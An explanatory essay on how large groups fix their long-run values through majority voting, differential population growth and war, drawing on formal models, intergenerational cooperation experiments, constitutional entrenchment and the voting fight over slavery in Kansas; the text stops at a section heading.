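# Majority Vote, Natural Selection and War as Ways a Large Group Fixes Its Long-Run Values

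## Three ways a group can settle its future values

Large groups of people rarely agree about what is worth pursuing for its own sake. They disagree about God, who counts as a full member of society and what they owe their descendants. Yet over a few centuries, some views usually prevail and others disappear. Sometimes a majority chooses a view by vote. Sometimes the people who hold one view come to outnumber the rest because they have more children or make more converts. And fairly often, a view prevails because the people who hold it win a war.

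"Values" here means whatever people or groups treat as worth pursuing for its own sake and would use their power to bring about. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) classes values as cultural traits, traits whose development depends on learning from other people. Each new generation learns from whoever is around to teach it, so a population's values can shift a long way without any adult changing their mind.

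In an invented population of 100 people, group A has 60 members, B has 30 and C has 10, and each group wants its own values to guide everybody's future. A wins a majority vote. Under natural selection, C takes over within six generations if its members have larger families than the others. In a war, B will probably win if its members are the better soldiers. According to *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), a chapter on the uses of such models, modellers trade clear explanation against specific prediction. This example is meant for clear explanation and predicts nothing about any real society.

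### Majority rule

In a majority vote, the group chooses between two options and adopts the one that more than half of the voters prefer. If group A has 60 of the 100 votes, its values beat B's, C's, and any compromise that A's members like less than their own programme. Only the number of votes matters, so A still wins 60 to 40 even if its members care only mildly and everyone in B would give up a year's income to win.

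The rule may not settle the question when no group has a majority. Suppose the numbers are instead 40, 35 and 25. A's members put B's values second and C's last, B's members put C's second and A's last, and C's members put A's second and B's last. A's values then beat B's by 65 to 35, B's beat C's by 75 to 25, and C's beat A's by 60 to 40. Voting theorists call this pattern a majority cycle. No option beats all the others, and whoever sets the order of the votes can make any of the three win.

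### Differential growth

Now suppose nobody votes. Each generation of C is 1.5 times as large as the one before, while A and B only replace themselves. C grows from 10 members to about 76 in the fifth generation and 114 in the sixth. A and B still have 90 between them, so C becomes a majority in the sixth generation, with about 56% of the group.

| Generation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
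| 1 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 24.2% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 42.7% | 21.3% | 36.0% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 18.1% | 45.8% |
| 6 | 29.4% | 14.7% | 55.9% |

The general formula is the replicator equation, which goes back to work on evolution and game theory by Taylor and Jonker (1978). In its generation-by-generation form:

new share = old share × (the group's growth factor ÷ the average growth factor)

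In the first generation the average growth factor is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05, so C's share becomes 0.10 × 1.5 ÷ 1.05, or 14.3%. In continuous time the equation is

dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

where x is the group's share, f is its propagation rate (the rate at which it grows through births, conversions or copying) and f̄ is the population's average rate, weighted by share. A group gains ground exactly when it grows faster than the average.

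C starts at one ninth the size of everyone else combined, and that ratio grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. C therefore passes half the total population when 1.5 to the power n exceeds 9, where n is the number of generations, at about n = 5.4. If C's advantage were 10% per generation instead of 50%, it would pass half in the 24th generation, about 600 years away if a generation takes 25 years. Departures matter as much as births. If a third of C's children leave for the other groups, its growth factor falls to 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 and C stops growing.

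C's growth factor has been fixed so far, but the equation also covers cases where a group's growth depends on how common it already is. Suppose that sharing your neighbours' values makes it easier to find a spouse or a business partner, so that each group's growth factor equals 1 plus its share. A then grows by a factor of 1.6, B by 1.3 and C by 1.1, so A's share rises to 66% in one generation and keeps rising. The largest group wins in this case, whereas under fixed rates the fastest-growing group wins however small it was at the start.

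The mathematics came from biology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* explains that "evolution" here can also mean change in beliefs and norms over time. In every historical case, a changing distribution of traits is not enough to show that culture evolves, because that depends on the mechanism behind the change, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions. For example, the table above could look exactly the same if a king had forced a few more people into C every generation.

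### Force

Economists model fights with a contest function, a formula that turns the relative strengths of the sides into their chances of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, list wars, lawsuits, lobbying, patent races and sport among its uses. In the most common version, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, each side's chance is

strength^m ÷ (the sum of every side's strength^m)

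If each member of B has three times the fighting strength of anyone else, the groups' strengths are 60 for A, 30 × 3 = 90 for B and 10 for C. With an exponent m of 1, B's chance is 90 ÷ 160, or 56%, against 37.5% for A and 6% for C. With an exponent of 2, B's chance rises to 8,100 ÷ (3,600 + 8,100 + 100), or 69%.

The exponent measures how reliably the stronger side wins. Jia and colleagues describe contests with a low exponent as noisy, and as the exponent approaches zero the fight turns into a lottery. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that as the exponent goes to infinity the stronger side becomes certain to win. He also notes that the result can be read as either a chance of taking the whole prize or a share of it. The two readings have very different consequences for values. B might have a 56% chance of imposing its religion on everyone,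 or it might end up with 56% of the land and leave the others to worship as they like on the rest.

B's lead depends on where the formula applies the multiplier. The sum above multiplies B's numbers by three before applying the exponent. Jia and colleagues give a version that applies the multiplier afterwards. With an exponent of 2, B's term is then 3 × 900 = 2,700 against A's 3,600, so A becomes the favourite at 56% and B drops to 42%. "Three times the fighting strength" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies how quality trades off against numbers. Headcount is also a poor guide because, in the models in Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, members of a group fight one another over the spoils as well as fighting outsiders, and the internal share of the fighting rises as groups get larger.

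Hirshleifer's main objection to Tullock's formula is that a side that commits nothing loses everything, so neither peace nor surrender can be a stable outcome. He proposes an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the sides' efforts. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side commits about 66 units of effort, while the second commits none and still keeps about 7% of the prize. He thinks this version suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. One would also expect a defeated people's values to survive in those conditions.

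### The mechanisms in combination

Real populations vote, grow and fight at the same time. Suppose A wins a vote today and the population votes again every generation. A loses its majority in the third generation, and no group has one through the fifth, which leaves room for bargains and majority cycles. In the sixth, C has enough votes to repeal whatever A decided, so differences in growth determine the outcome even though the population votes at every step.

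A can foresee this and try to protect its decision by requiring a two-thirds majority to reverse it. This is an example of entrenchment, which is any arrangement that makes a value or rule harder to change later than it was to adopt. The requirement delays C by only two generations, because C reaches half of the population in the sixth generation and two thirds in the eighth.

B has a motive to fight early, because its chance of winning a war is 56% now (with an exponent of 1) but will fall to 34% by the sixth generation, when C's strength will have grown to 114. B also has little reason to accept a vote that leaves it with nothing. Suppose A and C join forces against B, and a war would destroy a tenth of everything the groups own. If they fight, B can expect 56.25% of what remains, which is 50.6% of the original total, and the allies can expect 39.4%. Any peaceful division that gives B between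 50.6% and 60.6% is then better for both sides than fighting. Theorists of war call this set of settlements the bargaining range. This calculation assumes that the groups can divide what they are fighting over, which is reasonable for farmland but doubtful if the dispute is about which god the state will honour.

### Persistence, path dependence and lock-in

Persistence is how long a value or its effects last after the event that established it. Path dependence is how much a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. An outcome can have one without the other. Under fixed growth rates, C's eventual dominance is highly persistent but hardly path-dependent, because starting C at 5% rather than 20% changes only the date. If B wins the war at odds of 56 to 44, the outcome is path-dependent even if B's rule collapses a generation later.

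The meaning of "path-dependent" varies between fields. In *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, a paper on where economic activity settles, Allen and Donaldson use "path-dependent" only for permanent effects and "persistent" for those that merely last a long time. The essay *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* distinguishes among processes in which early conditions keep mattering, those in which only recent history matters, and those in which history does not matter.

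"Value lock-in" is the most contested of these terms. On the definition in the EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry, it is a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman chose a different test in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long analysis of whether artificial intelligence could make such stability feasible. For them, global value lock-in happens at a particular time if two things hold:

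- Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values.
- After that time, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those possibilities, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what nobody will change, rather than what nobody can change. They avoid the word "can" because it requires specifying who has which options, which is hard when the people in charge have no wish to use theirs. They acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a society that rashly commits to its first guess from one that has thought for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind. The definition also does not require any single value to prevail. If B conquered the population and destroyed C, A and B might take turns in power forever, and this would still be a lock-in because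 C's values would be permanently gone.

The philosopher Will MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape, while some of the cases that worry him most involve powerful people who could change society at any time but never do. He also points out that the definition sets no threshold for a "much smaller" set of possibilities, so lock-in amounts to a large amount of predictable path dependence. He looks for effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good one should expect the future to be.

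Finnveden and colleagues have in mind periods of at least millions of years. Written history covers only about five thousand years, so no historical case can be long enough to qualify. But history can show the same kind of narrowing on a smaller scale, in one country or region and over some centuries.

### Judging a historical case

Three questions about how a group settled its values are easy to confuse: which mechanism decided the outcome, whether the outcome lasted, and whether the people involved would have chosen it. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, a conqueror can impose a value that most people were about to adopt anyway, and a free vote can produce a settlement that collapses within ten years.

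Imagining the case without one of the mechanisms helps show which one determined the outcome. If A's law would have fallen in the sixth generation with or without an army, the army had little effect on the outcome.

In a divided population hardly anyone gets exactly what they want, so judging whether people would have chosen the result requires a standard. Assadi offers a useful one in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, where he defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He counts a compromise as chosen even if it satisfies nobody completely, provided it falls within the bargaining range of the dominant actors before the process began. A society can also choose to have competition, as when it sets up elections or markets for a purpose. The standard favors the powerful. A settlement between A and B that sacrificed C would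 pass if C was too weak to count as a dominant actor, so one still has to ask whose choice it was.

It is fairly easy to tell whether a value lasted, but a value can last without having been locked in. Suppose A's vote established a rule that every village must share its grain in a bad year, and the rule is still in force 250 years later. If A wrote the rule into a constitution that nobody else had the votes to amend, the original decision held it in place. But each generation may instead have argued about the rule afresh and decided to keep it. Or villages without the rule may have starved and the survivors copied their neighbours, in which case the rule would probably have spread even if A had lost the vote.

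*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson's review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), makes a related distinction between two ways values might stop changing. One power might take over and prevent any deviation, or decentralised competition in a stable world might keep favouring the same values. Hanson doubts that a long-lived holder is enough to keep values fixed, because firms, clubs, cities and nations can last more or less indefinitely and their values often change a great deal.

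Some values last a long time by chance alone. Suppose a value has a one in ten risk of disappearing in each generation, and nothing protects it. Its probability of surviving ten generations, or about 250 years, is 0.9 to the power 10, about 35%. Out of a hundred such values, about thirty-five would still be around, and historians would write more about those than about the sixty-five or so that vanished. MacAskill's book compares history to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape until it cools, and Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, lists "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the book's contentious claims. Chance survival could make values look as if they had become rigid even if they were no harder to change than before.

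Finnveden and colleagues define stability by what a very well-informed observer would predict after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Historians can observe only one run of events, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as attempts at change and comparisons with places that never had the founding event. If large and determined groups tried to overturn the grain rule and failed because of the two-thirds requirement, that suggests the rule was entrenched, but if nobody ever tried, it may simply have been popular. If the villages across the river, where A never held a vote, also share their grain, the vote probably explains very little.

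## Votes that protect or bind later generations

Only living people can vote, but their votes affect people not yet born. A majority can conserve a fishery or deplete it, and it can write a constitution that its great-grandchildren will find hard to change. Protecting later generations only requires today's voters to care enough to make sacrifices for them, while binding them also requires some way to stop later majorities from changing course.

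### Preserving a shared resource

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) used an online game with real money to test whether voting protects later generations. Each "generation" is five strangers who share a pool of 100 units, and each of them can take up to 20. If they take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another will follow. A purely selfish player takes 20, because later players cannot reward or punish earlier ones.

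When players decided individually, 68% of them took 10 units or fewer, a fair share of the sustainable total, but most pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that reached a second generation, only 4 still had a full pool, and no full pool reached the fourth generation. The researchers then started 20 new pools in which each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median, the middle of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

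Without a vote, one player who takes 20 ruins the pool even if the other four take 10 each, because the total is 60. Under the median rule, three players who propose 10 keep the total at or below 50 whatever the other two propose. If each player independently has a 68% chance of proposing 10 or less, there is about a 15% chance that all five do so and an 81% chance that at least three do.

Voting also changed what people chose, with 88% of voters proposing 10 or less. Hauser and colleagues attribute this to people who are willing to make a sacrifice if others make it too. Under the median rule everyone in a generation gets the same amount, so nobody has to worry about being the only one to hold back. If 88% of voters cooperate, the chance of a cooperative majority is almost 99%. A pool with an 81% chance of surviving each generation has about a 4% chance of surviving fifteen, compared with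 about 80% at the higher rate. In the researchers' simulations, which drew new groups from the players' actual decisions, survival after fifteen generations was 84%. The perfect record in the experiment was therefore partly due to luck and to the games being short.

Using the median proposal instead of the average keeps one greedy person from depleting the pool. If four people propose 10 and one proposes 20, the average is 12 and the pool collapses, but the median is 10. Rand explains in *Study suggests voting may be key to cooperation with future generations* (2014), a Harvard press release, that averaging would force cooperative people to propose 0 to cancel out a greedy neighbour. With the median, they can propose what they want.

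The vote also has to bind everyone. In another 20 pools, three of the five players had to follow the median of their own proposals, while the other two took whatever they liked without learning the result. In simulations based on these decisions, only 1.5% of pools survived fifteen generations, or roughly a one in four chance of collapse in each generation. In a blog post also called *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser and Rand describe partial voting as about as bad as no voting. The original article compares partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set emission limits for only some countries.

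### Replications and a contrary result

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the game with a stricter limit of 40 units. Generations that voted refilled the pool 87.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for those that did not. When players knew only that the limit lay somewhere between 30 and 50, the figures were 84.6% and 23.1%. Each condition had only ten pools, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

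Balmford and colleagues also separated the two effects of voting by simulating what would have happened if the median had applied to the amounts non-voters chose. With a known limit, refills rose from 19% to 33% in the simulation, while real voting produced 90%. Most of the improvement therefore came from people choosing differently because they knew there was a vote. With an uncertain limit, the median accounted for more of the improvement, raising refills from 8% to 56%, compared with 78% under real voting.

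Distrust within a generation seems to be a large part of the problem that voting solves. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) compared generations of one person with generations of three, without voting in either. In the first generation, 97.8% of the lone players took a sustainable amount, but only 69.9% of those in groups of three took a sustainable share. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found that letting members of a generation punish one another also partly succeeded in restraining them. The median rule seems to cope with some inequality. *Median voting and intergenerational sustainability under intragenerational inequality* (Ovsiannikov, Islam and Kotani, 2025) gave 210 participants unequal starting endowments and found that voting still reduced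 the amounts they wanted to harvest.

But voting doesn't protect later generations if most voters prefer a larger payoff for themselves. In *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (2020), groups of three Japanese students chose by majority between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced the payoffs of every later group by 900 yen. Most of the students preferred the larger sum, so in simulated sequences of groups based on their votes, groups chose the smaller sum only 9.25% of the time. The temptation is greater in this game because it offers no moderate option and a selfish choice shrinks what later groups receive instead of destroying it.

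In an experiment reported in *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability* (Halali and Perez, 2025), each generation could provide for later ones and also commit them to keep cooperating. Many people used the commitment option even though it cost them money. More pools survived, and later generations tended to keep using the option.

Later players would accept this because everyone in these games agrees that the units are worth having and knows that the next generation will want them too. The players disagree only about how much to give up. But a group deciding which god to honour, or whether some of its members may own others, cannot assume that its descendants will be grateful for what it preserves.

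### Majority cycles and the power to set the agenda

The median rule works well when the options lie along a single line, such as amounts from 0 to 20, and each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's ideal then beats every alternative in a simple majority vote, but disputes about values usually have more than one dimension.

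Suppose a priest, a teacher and a forester have to divide 100 units of public money among a temple, a school and a forest, and each wants as much as possible for their own cause.

| Proposal | Temple | School | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z, each by two votes to one, so the three proposals form a majority cycle.

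If the priest decides what the three vote on, two majority votes can give the temple 98% of the money, even from an almost equal split of 34, 33 and 33. The priest first proposes Z, and the forester votes for it because it raises the forest's share from 33 to 60. The priest then proposes 98 for the temple and 1 each for the school and the forest, and the teacher votes for this because the school gets nothing under Z.

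*The Evolution of Collective Choice under Majority Rule* (Okada and Sawa, 2020) explains that when policies differ along two or more dimensions, usually no option survives every majority challenge. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that, in that case, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Someone who knows the voters' preferences, controls the agenda and can call as many votes as necessary can therefore reach almost any outcome. William Riker, another political scientist, concluded that political outcomes "truly are unpredictable in the long run".

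Voters with foresight could resist. The forester should have rejected Z because the next vote would leave the forest with 1. But foresight is not always enough. Okada and Sawa cite a model by Kalandrakis in which three far-sighted people repeatedly divide a dollar by majority vote, with a randomly chosen proposer each time. Eventually, whoever proposes takes the whole dollar.

Okada and Sawa reach a more reassuring result in a model where proposals arrive at random and voters occasionally make mistakes. If one option beats all the others, the group spends almost all its time at that option in the long run. If none does and the rules require a large enough supermajority, the group settles among the policies that provoke the smallest possible opposing bloc. So McKelvey's theorem is better evidence about what a skilled agenda setter could do than about where an ordinary legislature will end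 up. For long-run values, the danger is greatest if someone controls the agenda once and can then make the result hard to reverse.

### Strong preferences and people without a vote

Equal votes also don't measure how much people care, which leaves room for bargains. Suppose 51 people would each pay one day's wages to ban a festival, while the other 49 would each pay a hundred days' wages to keep it.

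The minority could offer each member of the majority two days' wages, or its votes on some other issue, to drop the ban. Both sides would gain. But the bargain has to be enforceable, and it encourages people to exaggerate how much they care. It is also hard to strike when people think it wrong to sell a vote on the issue. A minority with this much at stake may reject the vote, as Protestant princes did in 1529 when a majority of the German estates ruled against them on religion.

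People who cannot vote are in a worse position, because a vote gives their interests no weight. Most voters in a slave society may sincerely believe they have reached a fair compromise with one another, even though they never asked the people they enslave. People not yet born also have no vote and, unlike enslaved people, cannot protest.

One proposal is to give some living voters an extra vote to cast on behalf of future people. When the Japanese experimenters gave every student an extra vote to cast for later groups, sustainable choices rose from 9.25% to 17.11%. When only one student in each group had an extra vote, they rose to 14.66%. About half of the extra votes went to the sustainable option, so many students used a vote meant for later groups against those groups' financial interests. In an earlier experiment that they cite, sustainable choices rose more, from 28% to 60%, when one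 member of each group spoke on behalf of later generations during discussion.

Proxies in these games know that later players want money, but a proxy who votes on the religion or family law of people two centuries from now has to guess what those people will value, and will probably guess that they will share the proxy's own values.

### Voting on the voting rule

A majority that wants its decision to last can change the rules for reversing it. *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, examines when such rules survive. In their model, a constitution consists of the number of votes needed for an ordinary change and the number needed to change that voting rule. A constitution is self-stable if no alternative voting rule would get enough votes to replace the current one.

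Suppose five people decide everything by simple majority, including changes to the rule. Three of them are wary of change and would prefer to require four votes. Simple majority is not self-stable, because those three can adopt the stricter rule. The other two cannot then reverse the change, because that would take four votes. Barberà and Jackson proved that every society in their model has some self-stable constitution. But if the same threshold must apply to both ordinary decisions and amendments, some societies have none, which is an argument for setting the two thresholds separately.

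Their voting rules treat everyone equally. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, also considers rules that take power away from particular people. He calls a voting method self-maintaining if people who use it would never vote to replace it. Voters judge a method by how often its decisions will match their own preferences. The table shows the results of this test for five voters, each equally likely to support or oppose any future proposal, independently of the others.

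| Who can approve a change | Match for people with a say | Match for people without a say |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 53% | – |
| Any three of the five | 69% | – |
| Any two of three named people | 75% | 50% |
| Either of two named people | 75% | 50% |
| One named person | 100% | 50% |

All five voters would give up unanimity for majority rule, because unanimity blocks too many changes they want. But under majority rule, any three of them can take the vote away from the other two, which raises their own figure from 69% to 75%. Two of the remaining three then lose nothing by moving to a rule that lets either of them approve a change alone, and either can use that rule to become dictator.

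Gafni proves that, for voters of this kind, only dictatorships are self-maintaining if indifferent voters may go either way. Every other method has some sequence of votes that leads to a dictatorship. If indifferent voters always keep the existing method, some power-sharing arrangements can survive. Larger ruling groups can also be stable if people want correct decisions as well as power, because many judges tend to do better than one. The stable group gets smaller as individuals become better judges and as more of politics consists of dividing up existing wealth.

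The proof has limits as a prediction about countries. It assumes that voters do not look ahead, and Gafni acknowledges that people who expected a dictatorship at the end might refuse the first step. It also assumes that people who lose the right to vote cannot rebel to regain it. The model is closer to the blockchain organisations that interest him, whose software applies the voting rules automatically. According to research he cites, the three or four largest token holders in each of four major organisations could together decide almost every vote.

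A formal rule binds people only as long as they keep following it. Gafni offers the US Articles of Confederation as a historical example of a group giving up unanimity, but the change did not follow the old rule. Amending the Articles required the consent of all thirteen state legislatures, and the drafters of the Constitution declared that nine states would be enough to bring it into force among those nine.

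Voters who do look ahead may reject an improvement because of what it would lead to. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, gives the example of an elite that rules an absolute monarchy. The elite and the middle class would both be better off under a constitutional monarchy, but the middle class would then have enough power to introduce democracy, which the elite likes least. Suppose the elite gets 5 per generation under absolutism, 7 under a constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy. Over two generations, the elite gets 9 if it accepts reform and 10 if it refuses, so it refuses.

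One of the better arguments for entrenchment is that people may accept a new system only if it protects them from what later majorities could do with it. A reliable promise that the change will go no further would solve this problem.

### Clauses beyond the reach of later majorities

Article V of the US Constitution gives two provisions extra protection from amendment. Amendments normally need a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, or a convention requested by two thirds of the states, and then ratification by three quarters of the states. But until 1808 no amendment could change the clause that prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. And no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

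Both promises fit the theory of Acemoglu and his coauthors fairly well. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia threatened to reject the Constitution if it allowed Congress to end the slave trade. Small states wanted protection against large ones. The promises helped the delegates agree on a union, but the bargain on the slave trade harmed people who had no vote in it.

The slave-trade clause delayed a decision for twenty years but did not settle the matter permanently. Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The Senate rule has no expiry date and is still in force. It gives each voter in a small state extra weight, and that weight has increased a great deal because state populations have grown at different rates. Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware in 1790, while California had nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming in 2020.

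It is unclear how firmly Article V protects each state's equal vote in the Senate. The text does not explicitly forbid amending this protection, so a later majority could try to repeal it first and then change the Senate. Legal scholars disagree about whether this would be valid. The states that benefit from equal votes have little reason to support either step.

In March 1861, after seven slave states had declared they were leaving the Union, Congress approved the Corwin Amendment. It had no expiry date and would have barred any future amendment that gave Congress power to abolish or interfere with slavery inside a state. The Senate passed it by 24 votes to 12, exactly the two thirds required. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War ended US slavery and made it irrelevant.

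The offer did not bring any of the seceding states back. A promise about what later majorities will do does little to reassure people who do not trust those majorities, however it is worded. But if the states had ratified the amendment, opponents of slavery would have had to repeal it, find a way around it or openly break it. A temporary coalition desperate to avoid a war came fairly close to giving slavery permanent constitutional protection.

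The German Basic Law, the constitution that West Germany adopted in 1949 during the Allied occupation, protects some principles from amendment. Two thirds of the votes in both legislative chambers can change most of the Basic Law. But Article 79(3) rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their participation in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaches those principles.

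Article 79(3) lets later majorities choose almost any policy but prevents them from legally abolishing the elections through which they choose. It would block the last steps in Gafni's path to dictatorship. However, Article 146 allows the German people to replace the Basic Law with a new constitution that they freely adopt. Lawyers dispute whether such a constitution would also have to respect the principles that Article 79(3) protects.

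German democracy has lasted since 1949, but that is weak evidence that Article 79(3) preserved it. No two-thirds majority has tried to abolish democracy there, so the clause has never had to stop one. The clause may have discouraged attempts, or most Germans may have wanted to keep democracy anyway.

### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions do not last long enough to bind many generations. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton put the median lifespan of national constitutions since 1789 at about 19 years. If half of the surviving constitutions failed every 19 years, fewer than one in 5,000 would reach the current age of the US Constitution, so the American case is a poor guide to what entrenchment usually achieves.

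Research has found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend, when they are more detailed and when more groups take part in creating them. A group that makes its constitution very hard to change may therefore encourage its successors to replace it entirely. The old constitution's values may still survive, because countries often copy large parts of the old text into the new one.

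By coincidence, 19 years is also the limit that Thomas Jefferson proposed. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden the next. He calculated from French mortality tables that a majority of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period, and that enforcing one for longer was an act of force.

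Jefferson anticipated the reply that later generations could repeal a law they disliked. He thought the power to repeal was much weaker than an expiry date, because representation was unequal, factions and bribery could capture legislatures, and every proposal had to get past several checks. A bad law could therefore survive long after most people had stopped supporting it.

Madison replied in February 1790 that some debts, such as the one from the War of Independence, pay for things that mainly benefit later generations, and that it is fair for those who benefit to share the cost. He also expected that if laws expired regularly, governments would lose the respect that comes with age, factions would fight over every renewal, and property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared their end.

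Madison's deepest objection was that Jefferson's principle would also undermine majority rule. If nobody is bound by an arrangement they did not personally accept, a minority has no duty to obey a majority unless its members once agreed to majority voting. Each new adult would have to agree to it too. He thought the only way to avoid this was to treat people as consenting to existing laws unless they object.

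If a majority leaves an ordinary law in place, that is good evidence that it accepts the law, because it could have repealed it. The survival of an entrenched rule is much weaker evidence that most living people accept it, because a minority can block its repeal. In the United States, thirteen of the fifty states can block any constitutional amendment, and a single state can refuse to give up its equal vote in the Senate.

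## Slavery decided by vote and by war, 1787–1888

When twelve men met in a London print shop in May 1787 to organise a campaign against the slave trade, slavery was legal in nearly every part of the Americas. Brazil, the last country there to abolish it, did so in 1888. Between those years, Parliament voted to abolish slavery in the British colonies, and the enslaved people of Haiti ended it there by defeating Napoleon's army. The United States tried to settle the question through elections but ended up fighting a war over it.

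### Popular sovereignty in Kansas

The Kansas–Nebraska Act of May 1854 opened Kansas to white settlers and repealed the 1820 ban on slavery there. Its sponsor, Senator Stephen Douglas, hoped to get the subject of slavery out of Congress by letting the settlers vote on it, an arrangement known as popular sovereignty. The act left the people of Kansas "perfectly free to form and regulate their domestic institutions in their own way" (House Divided, *1854 Kansas Nebraska Act*).

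Any white man over 21 who actually lived in Kansas could vote in the first election, but the Act set no minimum period of residence, so both sides had a reason to bring in voters. Opponents of slavery in Massachusetts set up a company that arranged cheap travel for settlers. Pro-slavery leaders in Missouri, just across the border, organised men who did not intend to settle.

A census of Kansas Territory in February 1855 counted about 8,600 inhabitants, of whom 2,905 could vote and 192 were enslaved. On 30 March, about 6,300 votes were cast for the territorial legislature. *A Standard History of Kansas and Kansans* (Connelley, 1918) lists only 1,410 of them as legal, less than half the number of eligible voters. Pro-slavery candidates won almost every seat.

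James Hale, a Missouri judge, described the election in a letter that Connelley reprints. Eight hundred men rode to Kansas from Hale's county. Their assigned precinct did not need them all, so many went on to Lawrence. The election officials there wanted voters to swear that they were citizens of Kansas. The Missourians proposed "inhabitants" instead, since they were in Kansas at the time, and soon voters did not have to swear at all. Hale voted twice, and one planter claimed to have voted 144 times. The crowd was so thick when Hale voted the second time that helpers lifted him over the roof of the polling cabin.

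The Missourians thought they were only copying the other side. At Lawrence, between 75 and 100 newly arrived Easterners also voted, and when a Missourian was asked whether he had a right to vote in Kansas, he answered that he had as much right as a man from Massachusetts. The Easterners had a better case if they meant to stay, but polling officials could not check anyone's intentions. A majority vote cannot settle who belongs to the electorate, because someone first has to decide who may vote on that question.

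The pro-slavery side might have won an honest election. Stephens, in *Speech of Hon. Alexander H. Stephens, of Georgia*, argued that illegal votes should not void a result unless removing them would change it. He pointed to the census, which showed that more voters had come from slave states than from free ones. He also cited witnesses who said that several hundred genuine settlers had arrived between the census and the vote. But many Southern-born settlers did not want slavery in Kansas, and armed crowds had kept some residents away from the polls, so nobody can know who would have won an honest election. If the pro-slavery side would have won anyway, the Missourians' fraud was a serious mistake, because it gave their opponents a good reason to reject the new legislature.

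### Two governments and 56 killings

The governor, Andrew Reeder, ordered new elections in several districts for May. Free-state candidates, who opposed slavery in Kansas, won all of these districts except Leavenworth. When the legislature met in July, its pro-slavery majority expelled the winners. The legislature then made it a crime to deny that people had a right to hold slaves in Kansas.

The free-state settlers set up their own government. They wrote a constitution at Topeka that banned slavery, ratified it in a vote that most pro-slavery men boycotted, and elected a governor. They also voted to keep free Black people out of Kansas. Many opposed slavery because they did not want to compete with slave labour or live near Black people, and their votes counted the same as the votes of settlers who thought slavery was a sin.

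President Franklin Pierce recognised the legislature that the Missourians had elected and declared the Topeka government to be in rebellion. In July 1856 federal cavalry broke up a meeting of the Topeka legislature. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded that year that a fair election in Kansas would require a new census, impartial officials and US troops at every polling place.

Watts (1995) checked the surviving records for *How Bloody Was Bleeding Kansas?* and found 157 violent deaths in Kansas between 1854 and statehood in 1861, and judged that politics was the main cause of 56. Newspapers had described Kansas as a battlefield. The political deaths included 30 people on the pro-slavery side and 24 on the antislavery side, and 38 of the 56 happened in 1856. In May 1856 the abolitionist John Brown and his followers killed five pro-slavery settlers in one night.

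The total depends on how one judges the killers' motives. Watts excludes an 1858 massacre in which a pro-slavery raider shot eleven captives and killed five, because he thinks the raider wanted revenge on his former neighbours. He also says politics may have contributed to 25 of the deaths he left out, which would bring the total to 81. Even that is a small number for a seven-year conflict. Watts cites an estimate that San Francisco had about 1,200 violent deaths between 1850 and 1853. The killings frightened people and drove some out of Kansas, but they were too few and too evenly divided between the two sides to decide which had the majority.

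### The constitutions of Lecompton and Wyandotte

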